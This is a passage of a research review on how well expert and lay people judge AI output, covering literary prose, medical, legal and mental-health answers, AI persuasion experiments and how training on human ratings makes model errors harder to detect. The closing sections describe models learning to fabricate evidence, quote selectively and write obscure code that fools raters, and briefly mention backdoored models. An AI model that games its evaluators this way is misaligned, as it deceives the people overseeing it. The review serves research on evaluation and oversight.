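An expert may have three advantages over a lay reader: knowing the facts, knowing the field's standards, and having time to check. Some readers have only part of this list. A doctor who skims an answer between patients knows the facts and the standards but has no time to check, and a patient with a free afternoon has only the time. Judging literary writing mainly requires knowing the standards, because short fiction contains few facts to get wrong.

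### Literary prose

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programs imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, the writers received 20 excerpts, a description of the style and a summary of what the new passage should contain, then wrote up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

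The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Participants chose either the better-written passage or the one closer to the author's style. For the style comparison, they also saw the author's original. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

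| Comparison | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The figures for prompted AI are calculated from the published odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For writing quality, the trained writers' odds ratio was 0.13, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as roughly an eight-fold preference for human prose. But their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. In a forced choice, that squares the ordinary odds:

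odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The odds ratio of 0.13 means that the trained writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. That is still a large difference from the general readers, who leaned toward the AI.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared the reasons the trained writers and 131 lay readers gave for their choices. Lay readers mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences. The trained writers said more about the narrator's perspective, the imagery and the syntax, and more often quoted the lines they were discussing.

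General readers also barely agreed with one another about quality. Their kappa for prompted text was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers. This need not be a failing, since tastes differ, but a developer who wants a model to meet the standards of literary fiction would learn little about those standards from these readers.

### Did the experts lose their cues, or did the text improve?

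The trained writers may have switched to the AI passages after fine-tuning because it removed the cues they relied on. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The higher the likelihood Pangram assigned to a prompted passage being AI-written, the less often trained writers chose it. This relationship was much weaker among general readers, and fine-tuning largely removed it among trained writers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning may have eliminated the clichés, awkward phrasing and ornate language that experts used to tell AI prose from human prose.

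However, clichés are also faults in literary writing, so a reader who marks them down is judging quality, even if the clichés reveal that a machine wrote the passage. Clichés also don't explain most of the writers' dislike. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the trained writers' choices, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25.4%.

The trained writers then chose the fine-tuned AI in 58% of quality comparisons, and their kappa for quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67. Lost cues alone also can't explain this result, because writers who saw no difference between the passages should have chosen each about half the time and agreed with one another less. They were apparently responding to something they all saw in the passages, so the text had probably improved by their standards.

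The improvement may not extend far beyond this task, which suited the fine-tuned models. The models had trained on whole books, while the human writers saw 20 excerpts and had to imitate someone else's voice. Passages of 450 words don't test plot or structure. The comparison used only 30 passages from fine-tuned models, one per author, while the earlier one had included more authors and models from two other companies.

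Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained writers after telling them which passages were AI-written, and some came to doubt their own choices. One had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen easier writing over something more unusual. Experts who compare many short passages may default to judging by ease of reading, much as lay readers do. Others said they no longer trusted themselves to recognize good writing, which could make them less useful as raters even if their first judgments were sound.

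There is no gold label for literary quality, so nobody can say which group was right about the prompted passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz in The New York Times in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. The quiz is good evidence of those readers' taste, but it doesn't show whether a trained writer's objections were justified.

### Facts that lay readers can't check

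Medicine has firmer standards than fiction, and a lay reader's mistakes can do more harm. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI's answers. Then 96 lay people read a selection of answers, without knowing who had written them, and said whether each was valid.

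| Source of the answer | Share that lay readers judged valid |
|---|---|
| AI, rated accurate by physicians | 95% |
| AI, rated inaccurate by physicians | 87% |
| Doctor on HealthTap | 81% |

One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who knows nothing about the condition may see the vaguer answer as merely cautious.

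If the physicians' ratings are taken as correct, these readers approved 95% of the accurate answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones, so their approval provides almost no information about accuracy. If their approval rate were used to estimate the share of accurate answers, a one-point error in that rate would shift the estimate by 12.5 points. Newer models make fewer medical mistakes than GPT-3, but readers who don't know the facts may be no better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

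The physicians' ratings are open to question. An answer could count as inaccurate if most of the physicians had marked it "maybe" rather than "no". The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers, which may have biased them despite their expertise. Three of them later rated the doctors' answers too, and their scores for the AI's answers were significantly lower. Six other physicians, who didn't know the sources, found no significant difference, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may therefore have been acceptable, in which case lay readers were right to accept them.

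Lay readers' low opinion of the doctors' answers may also have had little to do with accuracy. They reported understanding these answers less well, at 3.97 out of 5 compared with about 4.5 for the AI's. Several of the doctors' published replies are abrupt or garbled.

Knowing a subject may change what a rater looks for. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts with degrees and experience in seven fields, from biology to law, who spent 15–30 minutes per question comparing answers by Reddit users and GPT-3. The researchers analyzed 50 of the experts' written explanations and 50 by crowdworkers from an earlier OpenAI project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and six of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers more often chose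 an answer for being concise or specific, which they could judge without knowing the subject. The most common deciding factor for both groups was how easy the answer was to understand.

The contrast may be smaller than it appears from these counts. The two groups judged different questions, and the crowdworkers' explanations were optional and about a third as long, which left less room to mention accuracy. But some of the experts' comments clearly depended on knowledge of the subject. One expert noticed an answer's false claim that blood thinners break up clots. The error isn't apparent from the sentence itself, so a crowdworker would have had to look it up.

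Experts also shared other raters' bias toward longer answers, which they chose 68% of the time. This preference may have been partly justified, since the experts valued completeness. One expert preferred an answer about baldness because it gave two causes rather than one, but noted that both answers left out genetics.

### What more time can reveal

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built from real professional work, gave graders enough time to examine a document as a client or manager would, which most raters never get. Graders from the relevant occupation saw a request, such as one for a spreadsheet or slide deck, and compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing who had produced which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

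GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Lv and colleagues found almost the same rate among people who compared AI research reports and were told to spend 10–15 minutes on a typical pair. The tasks were different, and GDPval let its graders declare a tie, so the match may be a coincidence. But more time doesn't remove disagreement about which of two competent pieces of work is better. When OpenAI asked other experts to review cases where GPT-5 had lost to the human, 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's work ahead.

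These second opinions also show how bad each loss was, which a simple count of wins leaves out. Raters most often judged GPT-5's losing work usable but not as good as the human's. They called it catastrophic in about 3% of ratings, a category that covered mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

The graders cited both substance and appearance in their explanations. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues then wrote a prompt that made GPT-5 check its work, with most of the detail about layout, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. More than half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares, which a client would reasonably object to, so the gain isn't clear evidence that raters reward style. The blinding was also imperfect, because some models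 had a recognizable style and Grok's output sometimes included its name.

Sometimes an expert can read a text carefully and still not have enough evidence to judge it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) studied this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using proposals for research on language models. In an earlier experiment, expert reviewers had scored ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from human researchers. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of these ideas, 24 by AI and 19 by humans, to researchers who spent an average of 103 hours carrying each one out and writing it up. Without knowing where the ideas had come from, 58 experts reviewed the results. The table gives average scores out of 10.

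| Quality | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone tried them, but lower on every measure afterward. With only 43 projects, the final gap could be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why the AI's scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, since that difference was statistically significant on all four measures. For most measures, an idea's score before it was tried was also only weakly related to its score afterward.

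The first reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. The second panel had results to read and could see that some methods barely improved on simpler ones. It also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

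The way researchers carried out the ideas may have made the AI ideas look worse. They spent about 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one. In six AI projects, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. But Si and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded those six projects, and reviewers gave the two groups similar scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea.

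*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) attributes the gap to both the ideas and the judges, which fits this evidence. It doesn't explain why experts overrated the AI's proposals but not the humans'. One possible reason is that researchers tend to drop ideas they suspect won't work, so the ideas they write down have already been screened in a way readers can't see. A language model can write an equally convincing proposal without the experience needed to screen ideas this way. The study covered only ideas for new ways of prompting models. The gap may also be smaller now, because newer systems can run experiments before proposing anything.

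### When experts share a standard

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, studied expert judgment in law, where many questions have no single right answer. They had 16 contract law professors write short answers to the kind of questions students ask after class. The professors then compared anonymous answers by their peers and two Google AI systems, choosing the one they would rather give a student.

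The AI's answers won about 75% of their matches against the professors', and all 16 judges preferred the AI overall. Judges flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors'. Longer answers tended to win, but length and other measured style features didn't fully account for the AI's lead. Professors whose own answers had done well judged the AI no more harshly than the other professors did, so being good at answering questions didn't seem to help them find flaws that others had missed.

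This is strong evidence that the AI's short answers appealed to these experts, but weaker evidence that the answers were correct, because the judges stated a preference and nobody separately checked the law. The professors had also aimed to write each answer in three minutes without research, so the AI's answers were compared with quick replies rather than the professors' best work.

Salinas and colleagues argue that the judges applied a shared professional standard because they agreed more than a general preference for AI would produce. Agreement averaged about 77% on policy questions, 68% on questions about a particular case or statute, and 65% on both legal doctrine and hypothetical cases. If each judge had picked the AI's answer 75% of the time regardless of content, two judges would have agreed 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). By this rough calculation, agreement was well above chance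 on policy questions but barely above it on doctrine and hypotheticals. The judges may have shared a standard on policy questions, but their agreement on doctrine and hypotheticals may reflect little more than a general preference for the AI's answers.

### When experts hold different standards

Mental health is a harder case. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies by four AI models to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and self-harm. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practicing together, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

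The psychiatrists' agreement was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the variation in scores comes from differences between the replies and near 0 when it comes from the raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The most lenient psychiatrist gave an average score of 4.19, and the strictest gave 3.64. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about replies to people with ADHD, even though mistakes about suicide are the most dangerous.

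The widest gap, 1.7 points, was on whether a reply made its limits clear. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, and said in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy. Both applied their standards consistently, and the strict psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the lenient one gave a 4.

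Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's view. Pairwise comparisons would help if they differed only in strictness, since a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same reply. But the three psychiatrists also had different priorities. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another cared most about whether the reply would lead someone to seek help, and the third about whether it suited the user's culture and circumstances. A cautious but cold reply could satisfy the first psychiatrist and not the second, however the developer collects the ratings.

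With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common each view is in the profession. The low correlations may also exaggerate the disagreement, because correlations fall when the replies are similar in quality, even if raters' scores are fairly close. But the 1.7-point gap doesn't depend on that statistic, and the interviews explain it. Once someone has decided whether a chatbot must state that it is an AI, almost any careful reader could check whether a reply does so without psychiatric training.

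Researchers also use the word "expert" loosely. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited people who give advice in their work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counselors, and called them experts while acknowledging that they might not be. These raters ranked advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular Reddit replies to people struggling with self-discipline. They rated GPT-4o above GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. Their experience may have taught them what good advice sounds like, but the study can't show whether they could tell which advice would work, because it didn't follow anyone who took the advice.

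## Can persuasive text mislead a careful reader?

Persuasive text can change a reader's opinion, change what the reader does, or lead the reader to accept something false. Only the last is clearly a failure of judgment. Someone who supports a policy after reading arguments for it may have learned something, and someone persuaded to give to a charity may be glad of it later. But if an AI's argument leads a quiz-taker to pick a wrong answer instead of the right one they would have chosen, they have made the kind of mistake that matters in a rater. Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions, so its results don't necessarily show that readers were misled.

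### Opinions and donations

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes, and participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

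The human persuaders had strong incentives, including a £1,000 top prize for the more skilled groups. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the proposals and researched them in advance. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

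| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' pace, about 50 words per message and a minute and a half between messages. Without these limits, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly.

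AI also changed what people did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for one with a canvasser. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The AI's effect on opinion faded too, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

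All these people had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy. When responses were treated as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments moved support by 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

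Users in the covert group seldom saw an argument. Four in ten never saw the policy mentioned, and the mentions were brief. But this explains only part of the difference between the covert and open conversations, since the estimated effect on people who did see a covert argument was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's.

This is reassuring about chatbots and elections, but less so about rating. Raters have to read the output, so they can't avoid an argument by never raising the subject. And an answer that defends a wrong conclusion over several paragraphs is closer to the open conversation than to a passing remark.

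Recognizing an attempt to persuade doesn't seem to help readers much either. Participants in the open conversation clearly recognized that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but their views still shifted. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Warning people of the AI's intent didn't detectably weaken the effect, nor did roughly halving the length of its replies, but stopping it from using evidence and reasoned counterarguments did.

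### More claims, and more false ones

Evidence also seems to make AI persuasive on policy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, using strategies such as storytelling, moral appeals, and facts and evidence. Facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. In general, the strategies that produced more checkable claims persuaded more people.

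The more persuasive AI setups also tended to produce a larger share of false claims. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The most persuasive conversations therefore contained roughly seven false claims and 15 true ones, compared with an overall average of about one false claim and five true ones.

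The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. In the later experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, so participants' suspicions were nearly useless as a guide to accuracy. This isn't quite a test of fact-checking, since nobody asked these participants to check anything, and a person can suspect a mistake without suspecting a lie.

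### Wrong answers to factual questions

The experiment closest to a rating task is in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025). They paid 888 people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-option questions that mixed trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took it alone. The others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading them. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Quiz-takers knew only that their partner could be human or AI, and helpful or not.

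| Quiz-taker's partner | Correct when partner argued for the right answer | Correct when partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time and wrong about 30% of the time. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz-takers chose it about 45% of the time. If choosing an answer counts as accepting it, Claude's arguments raised the false positive rate by 15 points and the true positive rate by 12. Quiz-takers became more likely to accept whichever answer Claude defended, and because Claude argued for the right answer half the time, their overall accuracy hardly changed.

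Honest arguments did have some advantage over misleading ones. By these figures, Claude's misleading arguments made people miss about a fifth of the questions they would have got right, while its honest arguments helped them correctly answer about two-fifths of those they would have got wrong. People who know something about a question can use that knowledge to resist a bad argument.

That advantage may disappear with harder questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer. In the first experiment, the last conversation was always about a question the student had felt unsure of, and the AI always disagreed with the student's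 answer. It persuaded the student 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference small enough to be chance.

The students' confidence on these questions rose from 21% to 76%, where 0% meant they had no idea which answer was right. Their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. A developer who used these students' confidence to decide which ratings to double-check would have skipped many of the wrong ones.

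Seeing the correct answer after each conversation helped, but students who had just watched the AI get four questions wrong in a row still adopted its answer to the fifth 61% of the time. Without this feedback, the AI's record made no clear difference. People followed a consistently wrong AI 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%.

The quiz-takers in Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, grew warier of Claude. With each question, they became about 1.6 points less willing to follow it to a wrong answer, but not reliably less willing to follow it to a right one. Those who had stuck firmly to a correct answer despite its arguments trusted it less afterward. The difference may come from what people could notice for themselves. For the first four conversations, Jones and colleagues had picked two questions each student had confidently got right and two they had confidently got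 wrong, so a disagreement with the AI didn't show who was mistaken. Raters working outside their field are often in the same position.

In both experiments, researchers had told the model to argue for wrong answers, which developers don't normally do. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, but that telling it to give only accurate information greatly reduced its power to mislead. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found no sign that people who researched political topics with ordinary chatbots came to believe more misinformation. But raters must catch wrong answers however rare they are, and a model will often defend an accidental error as fluently as one it was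 told to argue for.

### Reading an argument instead of discussing it

Raters usually read a finished answer and can't question its author, which should weaken persuasion somewhat. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found conversations with a model 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model wrote. The figures imply that the written messages still moved opinion by about seven points.

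Written explanations can also mislead people about facts. The title of a 2024 paper states its main finding: *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation*. But making an explanation more persuasive doesn't always do more damage. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw the relevant facts and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also read an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

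The explanations made no clear difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style, which used exaggerated language, seems to have had no additional effect. These participants had some protection that raters often lack, because they could see the underlying facts at a glance and learned the right answer after every decision.

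### Judging the logic of an argument

A reader can also check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises without knowing the subject. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 people a short introduction to logical fallacies and had them rate the logical accuracy of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. People wrote all of the comments with AI assistance, but the researchers varied what they told participants about who wrote them.

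| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| Not stated | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, with little variation between labels. People who believed a human was mainly responsible therefore saw much less difference between good and bad reasoning, but they were about as confident as everyone else. They also finished the study about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less critically.

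Raters generally know they are judging AI text, and these results suggest that knowing this doesn't make them worse at spotting bad logic. It doesn't make them better either, since people who saw no label were at least as strict as those who saw "AI". The risk of missing a fallacy is greater when readers take AI text for a person's work. But a fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion, so rating it too highly isn't the same as accepting a false answer.

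Wording can affect readers' judgment, as labels can. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) used language models to add emotional appeals to fallacious arguments while keeping their logical structure. Readers' F1 score, which combines the share of fallacies they caught with the share of their flags that were correct, fell by 14.5% on average. Because the logic was meant to stay the same, this is fairly direct evidence that style alone can impair a reader's judgment.

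### How far this applies to raters

A rater typically reads quickly, may have no prior view of the question, is paid for accurate work, and often has a second answer to compare. Reading quickly does little to protect a rater from being misled, because the conversations in Jones and colleagues' first experiment averaged just over a minute. It also leaves less time to check claims, and an answer can contain more claims than anyone could look up in the time allowed.

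Raters with no prior view are easier to mislead. The less confident the students were in an answer, the more easily the AI changed it. Across all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident. Careful thinkers seem to fare better, as people who scored high on a measure of how much they enjoy demanding thought were the best at resisting persuasion. Flattery was the tactic most associated with success, so sycophancy may lead raters to accept wrong answers as well as to rate pleasant ones more highly.

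Payment for accuracy didn't prevent the errors in Liu and colleagues' quiz. It may have reduced them, but the quiz had no unpaid comparison group. Raters can also dislike being pressured. Velez and colleagues scored chatbot replies with a reward model, and covertly persuasive replies scored higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages. Training on ratings might therefore discourage obvious persuasion but not subtler arguments.

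A competing answer is probably the best protection of the four, because it can reveal a mistake the rater would have missed. The quiz-takers heard one adviser argue for one answer, which is a harder test than hearing two opposed debaters. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers, who saw both sides, usually preferred the correction to the persuasive false answer. But the second answer in a rating task often comes from the same model and may contain the same error, in which case comparing the two won't reveal it.

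## Does training on human ratings make errors harder for raters to see?

If training on ratings removes the mistakes that raters notice and leaves those they miss, a model's remaining mistakes will be harder to spot, even if the raters are as careful as before. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is in ordinary training.

### How selection changes a model's mistakes

Suppose 20% of a model's wrong answers are convincing, and a rater accepts 80% of those and 30% of the other wrong answers. The false positive rate is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 40%.

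Now suppose that a round of training scales the frequency of each wrong answer in proportion to how often the rater accepts it. (RLHF would do this in the ideal case if the reward were the logarithm of the acceptance rate and β were 1.) Convincing answers get a weight of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the others 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so convincing answers rise from 20% to 40% of the wrong ones. The table shows the effect of repeated rounds.

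| | Convincing share of wrong answers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 40% |
| After one round | 40% | 50% |
| After two rounds | 64% | 62% |

The rater hasn't changed, and would give any particular answer the same verdict as before. Only the mix of answers is different. In general, one round has this effect:

new false positive rate = old rate + (variance of acceptance rates / old rate)

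In the example, the rater's acceptance rate has a variance of 0.04 across wrong answers, so training raises the false positive rate from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.04/0.4 = 0.5. If the rater accepted every wrong answer equally often, the variance would be zero and training would not change the false positive rate. The danger is that raters predictably accept some kinds of wrong answers more often than others, and even a fairly accurate rater can do this.

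This example assumes that the share of correct answers stays fixed. If half of all answers are correct and the rater accepts 90% of those, approval rises from 65% to 70% and then 76%, with no gain in accuracy. But training on the rater's verdicts should also raise the share of correct answers, because the rater accepts them more often than wrong ones. If the same reweighting applies to all the answers, that share rises from 50% to 69% and then 80%. The remaining errors are still harder to catch, with the false positive rate climbing to 62%, but the rater accepts about 12 wrong answers per 100 outputs, down from 20, because the model makes fewer errors.

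Training on human ratings can make a model more accurate on a question only if the model sometimes answers it correctly. If the model always gets the question wrong, raters can only choose among wrong answers, so training favors the most convincing ones.

A flaw in the reward can also be hard to find before training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces one of two ordinary outputs 98% of the time and a third output 2% of the time. The third output gets the highest score, mainly because it triggers a flaw in the reward. Because this output is rare, the scores still track quality fairly well across the model's outputs, and a developer who checked them would find little wrong. Strong training on those scores then makes the model produce the third output often.

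*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that optimizing against a reward model eventually lowers the quality that the reward model is supposed to measure. If the text has become padded or strange, developers can often notice the decline by reading a few outputs. They are less likely to notice it when people also overrate the text that the reward model overrates.

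### An experiment with human raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF produces text of this kind. For the reading task described at the start, where raters have three minutes to judge a model's answer and argument about a long passage, they hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. In a programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a model's Python program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers had started with 45 recruits for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and dropped those who did badly during practice, such as people who blindly agreed with the model.

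The researchers fine-tuned small open models, with about 7 billion parameters, on example answers and then trained them with reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried both a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on Arena votes.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they used a reward that imitated the raters. In a pilot study, people typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the model was rewarded whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

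Raters then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. No rater judged the same question twice. After reinforcement learning, raters approved outputs more often in all three setups, though the outputs' accuracy barely improved in any of them.

| Setup | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
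|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance.

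Error rates rose for 71% of the reading raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward, and nine of the ten programming raters, so a few gullible people don't explain the results. The raters didn't try less hard either. Reading raters used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). The programming result is statistically weaker because only ten people took part (p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold).

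The researchers also trained models with a reward for correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that most of the harm came from what the imperfect rewards measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The increase from 41.0% to 65.1% is close to what two rounds of selection produced in the example above. But the models may also have learned new ways to argue, so the experiment doesn't show that selection among existing answers was the whole cause.

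### What the misleading answers looked like

Before reinforcement learning, the reading model often gave weak arguments for its wrong answers. It made up evidence that had little to do with the question, and in one case its argument started out supporting answer A and ended up supporting answer B. After the training, its arguments supported one answer throughout and used more convincing made-up evidence.

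In one example, the model was asked what would happen if funding moved to open-access journals, which are free to read. It wrongly answered that publishers would gain funds, and supported this with apparent quotations full of economic statistics. A rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. In other cases, the trained model selectively quoted real lines from the passage, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up.

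After training, the programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Raters who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a rater wrote. For one problem, the program written before training passed 58.1% of the full set of tests, and its clear structure helped the rater notice that it had missed a condition. The program written after training passed only 32.6%, but the rater couldn't follow its logic and accepted it after it passed the three tests the rater wrote.

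Raters also tended to look for common slips, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these. That is an improvement, but it removed a clue that the rest of the program might be faulty.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect the errors from the model's internal activity, but their detector did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment. Such detectors had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared.

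### Was the training realistic?

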